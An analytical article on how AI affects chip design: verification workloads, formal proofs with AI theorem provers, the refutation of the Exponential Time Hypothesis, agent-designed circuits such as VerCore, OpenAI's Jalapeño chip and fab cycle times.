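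A new policy at Intel offers a better test. Nenni (2026) reports in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* that Tan, the chief executive, now requires the first silicon to go to production. Engineers who need a second version keep their jobs, but those who need a third lose them. Tan says that Intel didn't have this culture before, and that teams have begun to take more care over bugs and reused blocks before tape-out. If Intel's success rate rises sharply while its tools, processes and ambitions stay much the same, its earlier respins were largely a matter of choice. But the rate could also rise because frightened engineers propose simpler chips or ship faults they would once have fixed, so answering the question also requires a record of what each chip was meant to do.

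## Can AI keep up with the growth of verification work?

The last worked example assumed an AI that checks a design four times as fast as people do. Whether that is realistic depends on what verification engineers spend their time on and how fast that work is growing. So far, companies have responded to the growth mostly by adding engineers and computers.

### More engineers and more computing

Verification took roughly half of project time in 2026, according to Siemens EDA. That share seems to have changed little in over a decade. *Part 8* of Siemens' 2018 survey reports an average of 53%, with no significant change since 2012, even though chips had become larger and more complex.

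Team sizes changed much more. From 2007 to 2014, the average peak number of verification engineers on a chip project grew by 12.6% a year, compared with 3.8% for designers. At those rates, the number of verification engineers grew by a factor of 2.3 over the seven years, and the number of designers by a factor of 1.3. The two groups have been similar in size since then.

| Survey | Verification engineers per designer | Designers' own time spent on verification |
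|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 0.6 (implied by the growth rates) | no figure |
| 2014 | about 1 | 53% |
| 2018 | slightly over 1 | 46% |
| 2020 | about 1 | 47% |
| 2022 | about 1 | 49% |
| 2024 | about 1.2 | about 50% |

The 2020 and 2022 figures come from Siemens' *Part 8* (2021) and *Part 8* of its 2022 survey. Both also report that processor projects often have five verification engineers per designer. For 2024, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) gives averages of over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. Siemens had changed how it found participants by then, so the small rise may not be real.

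If 12 designers spend half their time on verification, they add the equivalent of six people to the 14 specialists. That makes 20 out of 26 engineers, or 77% of the team. The true share may differ, because the two groups might not peak at the same time.

Verification work can grow faster than design work because the blocks of a chip can interfere with each other. Ten blocks form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of blocks roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check.

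Verification also uses a lot of computing. Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* reports that thousands of Nvidia engineers use billions of compute hours a year to run millions of tests. If a compute hour means one processor core running for an hour, each billion hours is equivalent to about 114,000 cores running all year.

Hiring may become harder. Siemens EDA cites a 2022 forecast by Boston Consulting Group and SIA, the US chip industry's trade association. They expected demand for chip designers in North America to rise by 50% by 2030, while the rate at which design engineers graduate would rise by only 1%.

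### Which parts need people, computers or better specifications?

Engineers start by writing a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. They also list the situations the tests should cover. Labour is the main limit at this stage, because the work requires people who understand both the design and its specification.

Computing capacity limits how many tests a team can run. If an AI writes ten times as many tests, running them will take about ten times as much simulation, unless the tests are better targeted. For every billion compute hours that Nvidia uses now, a tenfold increase would require more than a million cores running for a year.

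Debugging takes more of verification engineers' time than any other task: 44% in 2018, up from 39% in 2016. In AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026), the engineer Alex Starr describes test runs with millions of simulations and thousands of issues for engineers to group and rank, historically by hand for the most part. If AI made debugging ten times faster and changed nothing else, verification engineers would get through their work

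1 ÷ (0.56 + 0.44 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Suppose a test shows a memory responding to two requests in reverse order. An engineer can't call this a bug without knowing whether the order matters. If the specification doesn't cover the order, more labour or computing won't show whether it does. An AI could notice the gap and propose a rule, but the people who design the neighbouring blocks and the software would still have to agree to it.

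### What do AI tools do now?

The 2026 Siemens survey was the first to ask about AI. According to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants use it beyond evaluations and pilots, but only 9.0%, or about 54 people, describe it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The most common uses are debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles are connecting it to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results, rather than cost. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% doesn't show how many engineers use large language models.

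The low first-silicon success rate in the same survey is weak evidence of how well the newest AI tools work. Engineers learn how many spins a chip needed only after it is manufactured, so many of the surveyed chips probably went through verification before those tools existed.

The largest claimed speedup is from the software vendor Cadence, which announced AI agents that it says make a verification loop over 40 times faster, cutting a typical five weeks to less than a day. But in the announcement, Cadence doesn't compare the agents with engineers doing the same task without them, or report how many bugs each approach would miss. One loop is also only part of a project. Starr also says that AI speeds up the sorting of failures at AMD, but gives no measurements.

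A more convincing experiment would plant known bugs in a design and give two teams, one with AI and one without, the same time and computers. The number of bugs each team found would be a better measure than coverage, since a test can reach a situation without checking that the chip handles it correctly.

Assertions are a good example of why evaluation is difficult. An assertion is a rule about the design that software can check during simulation or try to prove. An AI that translates English requirements into assertions has to get the syntax, the meaning and the timing right. Suppose the specification requires an answer within four clock ticks, but the AI starts counting one tick late. The assertion will run without errors and pass on a correct design, but it will also accept an answer that takes five ticks.

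Zheng and colleagues find the same problem across the field. Generated tests, assertions and repairs can pass every available check without capturing what the designers intended. They conclude that language models work best when simulators and proof tools check their output. One system they review, nl2sva, translates English into assertions with feedback from a proof tool. However, they describe its evaluation as a proof of concept that needed substantial human help.

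### Proving that an arbiter never grants two requests

Formal verification could save both labour and computing, because one proof can replace any number of tests. An arbiter, a circuit that decides which unit may use a shared resource such as a memory, shows how it works. Suppose units A and B each have a request signal, *r*(A) and *r*(B). The arbiter stores two token bits, *t*(A) and *t*(B), and grants a request only to a unit whose token bit is 1:

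*grant*(A) = *r*(A) AND *t*(A)

*grant*(B) = *r*(B) AND *t*(B)

Reset sets *t*(A) to 1 and *t*(B) to 0. The two bits swap values at every clock tick. The property to prove is that the two grants are never 1 at the same time.

| *t*(A), *t*(B) | Can the arbiter reach this state after reset? | Could it grant both requests? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | yes | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | no |
| 0, 0 | no | no |
| 1, 1 | no | yes |

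A model checker, the usual kind of formal tool, can explore every state the design can reach from reset. This design has two such states, with four combinations of requests in each, so the tool has eight cases to check. None of them produces two grants, which completes the proof.

Larger designs have too many states to list, so tools often use induction. They show that a property holds at reset, and that if it holds at one tick it must also hold at the next. Applying induction directly to this arbiter's property fails. If both token bits were 1 and only A requested, there would be one grant and the property would hold. At the next tick both bits would still be 1, and if both units requested, both would get grants. The arbiter can't reach a state where both bits are 1, but the property by itself doesn't exclude it.

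The remedy is to prove a stronger statement, called an invariant: exactly one token bit is 1. This is true at reset, and swapping the bits keeps it true. It also rules out two grants.

The tool can check this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Here, the formula requires exactly one token bit to be 1 now and both to be 1 after the swap. Both new bits can be 1 only if both old bits were 1, which contradicts the first requirement. The solver therefore finds no solution, so the invariant can't fail.

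### Why large designs are harder

Size alone doesn't make a proof hard. An arbiter of the same kind for 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of token bits but can reach only 100 of them, and the same one-line invariant covers them all. The hard part is finding an invariant when the reachable states have no such simple pattern. In a processor with several cores, the invariant may have to relate the contents of every cache to every message still travelling between caches.

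A tool can avoid the search for an invariant by checking a limited number of ticks. It makes one copy of the design's logic for each tick and uses the SAT solver to search for any sequence of inputs that breaks the property. For a block with a million gates, 1,000 ticks produce a formula with about a billion variables. Even if the solver could solve it, the result would cover only the first microsecond after reset on a 1 GHz chip.

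Engineers therefore divide a design into blocks and prove each one correct under assumptions about its neighbours. For instance, when proving an arbiter correct, they might assume that the units connected to it never withdraw a request before getting a grant. Someone then has to prove that every connected unit behaves this way, or the arbiter's proof may not apply to the real chip.

### Does AI theorem proving change this?

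Most formal checking of chips uses model checkers, which usually verify one version of a design at a time. An engineer who has checked an arbiter for eight units has to run the tool again for sixteen. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that model checkers report only a pass or a failure, so nobody can reuse their reasoning.

The alternative is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step of a written proof. One Lean proof can cover an arbiter with any number of units. *Rtl2lean* (2026) notes that such proofs can also hold for any input and any length of operation. Until recently, experts had to write most of the proof by hand, including the invariants. *Rtl2lean* translates existing RTL into Lean and uses a language model to supply the intermediate steps.

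Yang and colleagues' system, CircuitProver, works in a similar way. Ordinary software translates a circuit into Lean, and an AI agent turns the English specification into a theorem, plans a proof and revises it when Lean rejects a step. The system stores successful strategies and general theorems for later use. After proving that a carry-skip adder works, for example, it kept a theorem that an adder of any width is correct if each of its small blocks is correct.

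CircuitProver solved all 63 tasks in a comparison with a plain AI agent, which solved 58 and needed twice as many rounds on average. The five-task difference is not decisive, because if the two systems were equally good, all five failures would still fall on the same system in about one of every 16 such experiments. The stored knowledge also reduced verification time by 23.2% and proof length by 16.3% on related tasks.

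The plain agent's 92% is probably the more important result, because it suggests that general AI models can already write many of these proofs without special help. But the tasks were small. Of the 63 tasks, 34 concerned arithmetic, and the larger examples were multipliers and dividers from two open-source processors. The full design of one of those processors, XiangShan, has millions of nodes.

AI has written much larger proofs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely by itself, produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A chip proof might need as many steps, though most would be far less deep.

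Proofs about real software are closer to what chip designers need. Researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 places where existing tests feed data into the libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

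That works out at about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point. Nobody is likely to read them all, and nobody has to, because software checks the steps. Proofs are therefore a good task for an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, because a wrong step wastes time but doesn't let a bug through. People still have to read the theorem and make sure it states what they want.

The library proofs had an advantage here, because almost every program should run without crashing. Chips have some equally general requirements, such as never getting stuck, and an AI could try to prove these for many designs without knowing their purpose. To prove that an AI accelerator does its job, the AI would first need an exact description of that job.

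AI therefore seems likely to remove much of the labour that has limited formal verification to selected parts of a chip. How much it can do on a whole chip is less certain, because none of these results involves a design of that size.

### What the 3-SAT result means for chip tools

Model checkers rely heavily on SAT solvers, so a faster way to solve SAT problems could speed up verification. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast SAT problems can be solved. This major result in theoretical computer science won't make chip tools faster.

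The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT formulas, which consist of clauses with three items each, where each item is a variable or its negation. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), a formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes at least one item in every clause true. Software can translate a circuit into this form with roughly one variable per gate, so the hypothesis applies to formulas from chip design.

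Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains the result. The hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. Apart from a less important factor, OpenAI's algorithm needs at most

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*))

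steps, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero, so no fixed *c* can work.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If *C* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction for a formula with 65,536 variables is 4 ÷ √16 = 1. The bound is then 2ⁿ, which is no better than trying every combination of values. The fraction falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷, far more than any computer could store.

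The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs to become useful. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it searches every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values must follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. One such clause can rule out an enormous number of cases. CDCL can still take exponential time on the hardest formulas, but formulas from real designs usually have enough structure for it to run much faster. The hypothesis concerned only the hardest formulas, so it never limited chip tools.

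Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL. He gives no argument there, but Szeider's calculation makes the prediction easy to believe for the current version.

The refutation also doesn't show that every problem once thought hard is easy. Many proofs that a problem has no fast algorithm assumed the hypothesis. Those proofs no longer establish their conclusions, which may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't solve the problem of proving that a chip will never break a rule, however long it runs, which is in general harder than 3-SAT.

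How AI found the result may matter more for chip design than the result itself. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, while writing about 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). An AI that can do this might also find a better practical solver using a different approach. Such a discovery could be valuable, because solvers have gained about as much from better algorithms as from faster computers over the past two decades.

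### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect theorem prover can prove only the property someone gives it. An arbiter that ignored every request would never grant two at once, so it would satisfy the property proved earlier. To exclude it, engineers need a second property, for example that a unit that keeps requesting gets a grant within two ticks. The token arbiter has this property too, because each unit holds the token on every other tick.

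Neither property covers a unit that makes a request for a single tick while the other unit has the token. The arbiter ignores that request. This is harmless if the unit's designer knew to make it keep requesting, but a bug if the designer expected the arbiter to store the request. Nobody can tell from the arbiter alone whether the arbiter or the unit is wrong.

A proof also depends on its model of the hardware. The arbiter's proof assumes that the token bits change only by swapping. If a charged particle flips the 0 to a 1, both bits will be 1, and they will stay that way until the next reset, because swapping two 1s changes nothing. The arbiter can then grant both requests, even though every step of the proof is correct. Engineers can add bit flips to the model and prove that a more elaborate arbiter recovers from them, but they have to know which physical faults to include.

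The proofs about software libraries have the same limitation. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled environment of Linux on a RISC-V processor. A logic bug in the real processor could still crash a library that Claude had proved safe.

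## What have chips designed with AI shown so far?

AI agents can now take a small circuit from a written specification to a finished layout, but few of their designs have been manufactured. A design that exists only as a file can show whether the agent got the logic right and can use the tools, but not whether the finished chip would behave as the models predict. OpenAI's Jalapeño offers better evidence on that point because it has come back from the factory, though people designed it with a lot of help from AI.

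### Layouts that only software has checked

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on 24 digital and 9 analog design tasks. Each agent received a specification and had to deliver a layout. For a digital circuit, it chose how to organise the logic and ran the layout tools. For an analog circuit, it chose how to arrange and size the transistors.

Separate evaluation software then ran functional tests and physical checks on each submission. It calculated the timing and power of the digital circuits from their layouts. It simulated the analog circuits with their parasitics, the small unwanted electrical effects of the drawn wires and devices.

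Of the layouts submitted, 25.0% of the digital ones and 35.2% of the analog ones passed. The total of 396 runs is consistent with each agent attempting each task twice, which would mean that 72 of 288 digital layouts and 38 of 108 analog layouts passed.

These rates aren't comparable with the 5% in Siemens' survey. A company would normally catch and repair a layout that failed such checks before tape-out, so most of the agents' failures would waste computer time rather than masks. But a layout that passed could still contain the rare logic errors and physical faults that cause respins.

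The higher analog score is surprising because analog circuits cause so many respins, but it may not mean much. The gap is only about twice its standard error, even if every run is treated as independent, and the analog tasks may have been easier. The evaluation also relied on transistor models, so it couldn't reveal errors in those models.

Wong found that agents had trouble anticipating how a choice at one stage of design would affect another. For example, an agent might add a register to speed up a circuit, but the register would make each output arrive one clock cycle too late for the neighbouring block. Agents also lost valid designs while trying to improve them, and failed to repair faults they had already diagnosed.

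Ordinary software could keep some designs from being lost by saving every valid version. The failed repairs are more worrying for anyone who hopes AI will need fewer rounds of building and testing. Faster test results from the factory won't help an agent much if it can't fix a fault after diagnosing it.

The best agent did even worse on a benchmark that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026. The agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents, which sells chip-design automation, made the benchmark hard on purpose, so the score doesn't measure the share of a chip engineer's work that AI can do.

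### VerCore

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a more impressive result in *Design Conductor*. An AI agent built by their company, Verkor, designed a complete processor core, VerCore, in 12 hours. Its only brief was a 219-word request for a simple processor that ran the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that shows exactly what a RISC-V processor should do at each step.

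The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote the RTL and tests for each part, and ran whole programs on the assembled design. Whenever the design's results differed from Spike's, the agent searched the recorded signals for the cause.

In one case, the processor jumped to a new point in a program but failed to discard an instruction it had already fetched from the old one. That instruction ran and wrote a number to the wrong register. The agent found the mismatch, traced it to the logic that should have discarded the instruction, and proposed a fix.

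Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. It took several versions of the processor to layout and compared their timing. The best had reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the 1.6 GHz target, when Verkor ended the run after a set amount of AI use.

The agent made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the circuit, as if RTL ran line by line like a program. It corrected the error using timing reports from the layout tools. VerCore's success therefore came from fast trial and error rather than from getting the design right the first time. The agent could make many attempts because software evaluated each one quickly.

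Foundries also can't manufacture VerCore from its current layout. Verkor used ASAP7, a set of design rules and transistor models that researchers created to imitate a 7-nanometre process. No foundry runs that process, so someone would have to lay out the core again for a real one, which would change its speed.

The core is also tiny, at 2,809 square micrometres without its caches. About 300,000 copies would fit on the largest chip that factories can normally print in one exposure. Krishna and colleagues say that their agent also fixed faults in a much more complex processor, but they give no measurements of that work. They say that teams using such agents could tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, though they expect experienced architects to remain essential.

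RISC-V processors are especially easy for AI to design. The instruction set has an exact definition, and the Spike simulator produces the correct result for any test program. The designer of a new AI accelerator might have to write an equivalent reference first. Engineers have also published many RISC-V cores, and *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges the objection that the underlying AI models may have been trained on them.

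The same paper partly answers that objection. A newer version of the agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for TurboQuant, an algorithm that compresses the data a language model keeps about earlier text. A model had far fewer existing designs of that kind to copy. Still, Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, notes that companies keep most real chip designs private. An AI trained on public designs may therefore have learned little about how engineers build the most advanced commercial chips.

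### Designs running on FPGAs

Architect Labs, a startup that Huxiu describes as rebuilding chip development around AI, announced a design called Redwood in August 2026. The company says the design took less than two weeks and runs on an FPGA.

Testing on an FPGA can reveal errors that simulation misses. The battery monitor described earlier passed three simulations but gave wrong answers on an FPGA. But an FPGA contains none of the final chip's transistors, so Redwood's demonstration provides almost no evidence about the speed, power use or yield of a manufactured version.

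*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) shows more clearly how agents use physical tests. AI agents extended a simple processor and tested it on an FPGA board, while a person set the goals, suggested broad improvements and decided when to stop. The log lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the board.

The agents ran nearly 29 simulations for each run on the FPGA board, so they did most of their trial and error in software, as human chip designers do. The numbers can't show how many factory runs such agents would need, because a failure on an FPGA costs so little.

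### Jalapeño in silicon

Jalapeño is a chip for inference, which means running trained AI models. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it on 24 June with Broadcom, a chip company that helps customers turn their designs into silicon, and Celestica, which works on the boards and racks. Engineering samples were already running AI models in the lab at the planned clock speed and power.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that, at peak, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison, and found that Jalapeño also does more work per watt than those.

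This is an unusually good result for a company's first chip. Google's engineers kept their first TPU simple so they could finish it quickly, but OpenAI's engineers took more risks. They gave Jalapeño cores that can run instructions out of order, and they were among the first to use HBM4, a new generation of high-speed memory that sits beside the processor.

Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's performance simulator, chilisim, comes within 5% of measurements on the chip. That is impressive for such a complicated chip, but OpenAI may have adjusted the simulator after the first samples arrived. If it did, the simulator's accuracy comes partly from testing the chip, and the 5% figure doesn't show how well it predicted performance beforehand.

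### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes no advanced high-performance chip has done it faster. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's hardware chief Richard Ho, Lorica (2026) mentions also hearing a figure of 19 months.

The nine-month and 16-month figures start from different events. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, counts nine months from the first RTL. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI was hiring the team. They date the tape-out to November 2025, so the RTL must have begun around February 2025.

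OpenAI already had an architecture concept in late 2024, according to the timeline it showed at the conference, so the nine months exclude the early work on what kind of chip to build. They also exclude everything after tape-out. One line of the June announcement includes the phrase "from design to production in nine months", but the fuller account in the same announcement gives tape-out as the endpoint, and volume production had not begun.

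Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI chip. OpenAI took roughly a year to get Jalapeño from concept, in late 2024, to tape-out. That is about a third to a half less time, which is still remarkably fast for a new team.

### How much did AI contribute?

OpenAI credits its models with making the nine-month schedule possible. The models explored ways of building circuits and shortened each round of design, measurement and verification. At an industry event, Ho described engineers launching hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, identify what went wrong and change the settings of the design tools.

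This seems to have changed how the team worked. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI let the specification develop along with the design, and engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Late changes are usually dangerous because engineers have to repeat so many checks. Agents that can rerun the checks overnight greatly reduce the work of a late change. But OpenAI's accounts don't include the number of bugs the late changes introduced, so it's hard to know whether the agents also made them safe.

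The best measurements are of chip area. AI helped shrink the matrix engines, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, by 10%. It helped shrink the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. These savings apply only to parts of the chip. If the matrix engines fill 30% of it, making them 10% smaller frees 3% of the total area.

In November, OpenAI confirmed that the manufactured chip contains circuits its models had optimised. This matters more than the size of the savings, because it means AI-designed circuits have been manufactured and work. Arithmetic circuits are a natural place to start, since software can often prove that a smaller multiplier gives the same answers as the original.

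Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the models greatly reduced area and took weeks off the schedule. But he didn't think any of their optimisations were beyond human designers.

A saving of weeks explains only a small part of the difference between Jalapeño's schedule and a normal one. But Brockman was talking about optimising circuits, and the agents may have saved more time on verification and debugging. The published accounts don't break down the time saved by task, and no second team built the same chip without AI for comparison.

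Factors other than AI may explain much of the speed at least as well. Shan and colleagues point to a very strong team, heavy spending and pragmatic design decisions. Google's first TPU is also evidence that a good team can move this fast without modern AI. That project took 15 months, so if manufacture and testing took five, the design took about ten. The TPU was a far simpler chip, though, so matching its pace with Jalapeño is still a considerable achievement.

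Broadcom probably saved OpenAI a lot of time too. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas. OpenAI also credits Broadcom with the silicon implementation, which turns a design into something a foundry can make.

The announcement doesn't say how much of Broadcom's contribution came from earlier products. Jalapeño's high-speed network connections are on a separate small chip, made on a slightly older version of the 3-nanometre process than the main chip. That would make it easy to reuse a proven design, but it doesn't show that Broadcom did. If Broadcom did reuse one, a company without such a partner couldn't expect the same schedule just by using the same AI models.

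### Did Jalapeño need a respin?

Jalapeño's first silicon meets the weakest definition of first-pass success. It starts up, runs large models and beats its competitors. These results don't show whether OpenAI could send it to production unchanged.

Shan and colleagues report that all the August results came from A0, the first version of the silicon. A second version, B0, was already in the factory. Jalapeño has therefore had at least one respin, and probably a full one, because a new letter commonly means that the transistor layers have changed, while a new number means that only the wiring has. Raspberry Pi used this convention when it changed only the RP2350's metal wiring and went from A2 to A4.

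B0 should do about 25% more work per watt than A0. OpenAI has also improved tracing, which records what the chip does as it runs and was limited on A0. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that the laboratory chips run at 1.70 GHz and that OpenAI plans to reach 1.80 GHz, but it doesn't link the increase to B0.

None of this means that A0 had a fault serious enough to keep it out of production. OpenAI has more trouble getting electricity for its data centres than buying chips, so work per watt is very valuable to it. The company wants 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029. At that scale, getting 25% more work per watt is equivalent to adding 2.5 gigawatts of A0 chips. That would justify paying for new masks even if A0 were flawless.

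Whether Jalapeño would count as a first-silicon success in Siemens' survey depends on which version OpenAI puts into production first. If it is A0, the chip counts, and B0 is an upgrade. If OpenAI waits for B0, Jalapeño will have taken at least two spins. Waiting for B0 looks more likely, because Shan and colleagues give B0 the same top speed that OpenAI presented at the conference as Jalapeño's specification. But OpenAI hasn't said which version it will use first, and it could use A0 in a few early systems.

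Two spins would be ordinary for the industry, where the average is probably between two and three. It would fit the idea that companies use better tools to attempt harder chips. OpenAI's engineers put out an ambitious design quickly and improved it on the second pass, when they could have used the time AI saved to check a more conservative one.

### From tape-out to volume production

Sources differ on when the first samples arrived. In late August, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had spent only three months testing real silicon, which puts the arrival around the end of May. According to ServeTheHome's summary of OpenAI's timeline, Codex, the company's coding agent, was running in early 2026. Both accounts can be right if the earlier run used an emulator. Otherwise, the samples arrived months earlier than Shan and colleagues thought.

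The date affects how much OpenAI could have learned from A0 before sending B0 to the factory. If the samples came in late May, engineers had less than three months to test them and finish the new layout. They would probably have planned some of the changes before the samples arrived.

| Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the team and begins design work | Shan and colleagues |
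| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| Early 2026 to late May 2026 | First samples arrive | sources disagree |
| 24 June 2026 | OpenAI announces working samples | OpenAI |
| 25 August 2026 | Benchmark results from A0, with B0 in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
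| 2027 | Production grows, with most output late in the year | Shan and colleagues |

The last two rows are plans. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing to run it at scale. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI and its data-centre partners will collect reliability data through January.

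If deployment begins in December 2026, it will come 13 months after tape-out and about 29 months after OpenAI started hiring. An AI that instantly did all the work before tape-out would have cut the project from 29 months to 13, making it 2.2 times as fast. Most of the chips will arrive around two years after tape-out. If the project is measured to the end of 2027, the same AI would have cut it from about 41 months to 25, making it 1.6 times as fast.

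AI can also shorten the work after tape-out, much of which is programming. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to get three models running well on the chip in two months, although its original production plan hadn't included those models. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

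But the faster programming hasn't put OpenAI ahead of Nvidia in getting chips to customers. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, a month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño, and Rubin systems were starting to ship by August 2026. Rubin took ten months from tape-out to first shipments, compared with a planned 13 for Jalapeño. Nvidia has far more experience of mass production and established suppliers, and a better design tool couldn't give OpenAI either. Shan and colleagues expect the remaining obstacles to be mostly physical, such as how many chips OpenAI can get made and how well it can install and run them.

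## How long does one round of manufacture and test take?

On an advanced process, engineers typically wait four and a half to seven months between tape-out and the first packaged chips. If those chips need a respin, the team must wait most of that time again, even if an AI finds the fault and fixes the design within minutes.

### From tape-out to a packaged chip

Mask making comes first. A mask shop draws each layer's pattern with electron beams, then inspects and repairs the mask. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* gives an average of 11 days per mask for processes between 7 and 11 nanometres. The shop works on many masks at once, and the factory can start as soon as the first ones arrive, so a set of 80 masks doesn't take 80 times as long as one. The newest chips also need masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest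 patterns. Semiconductor Digest reports that 70% of experts surveyed in 2022 expected EUV masks to remain slower to make in 2024.

Drawing masks faster saves only a little time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* describes a machine with 262,144 beams that draws a mask in 10 hours instead of 30. That saves less than one of the 11 days, so most of the time must go to data preparation, inspection, repair and queues.

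The wafer then spends months in the factory, or fab. The US chip industry's trade association says on EMSNow that this takes about 12 weeks on average but can reach 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Ishimaru puts it at nearly six months in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, but he is an executive at Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that hopes to win customers by being fast, so he has a reason to make ordinary fabs look slow. Final assembly and testing add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components.

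Bring-up times vary much more. Microsoft had AI models running on Maia 200 within days, while OpenAI was still testing Jalapeño after three months. Reliability qualification often includes a 1,000-hour heat test, which takes about six weeks and can overlap with bring-up.

| Stage | Typical time on an advanced process |
|---|---|
| Making the first masks | about 1½ weeks |
| Wafer processing | 14–20 weeks |
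| Packaging and testing | 4–8 weeks |
| Bring-up | days to several months |
| Reliability qualification | six weeks or more, partly alongside bring-up |

### Estimating the time in the fab

Fabs build a chip layer by layer. For each mask, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print the pattern, add or remove material, and clean and inspect the result. Because the work is so repetitive, the standard estimate of fab cycle time is simply

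*t*(fab) = *n*(mask layers) × *d*(days per layer)

Robert Leachman, who studies fabs at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that a typical fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. EmbeddedRelated compares several other benchmarks and estimates 1 to 2 days per layer, with the upper end more likely.

| Days per layer | 28-nanometre process (45 layers) | Leading-edge process (80 layers) |
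|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 days | 64 days |
| 1.5 | 68 days | 120 days |
| 2 | 90 days | 160 days |

The middle row agrees with *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), which gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process.

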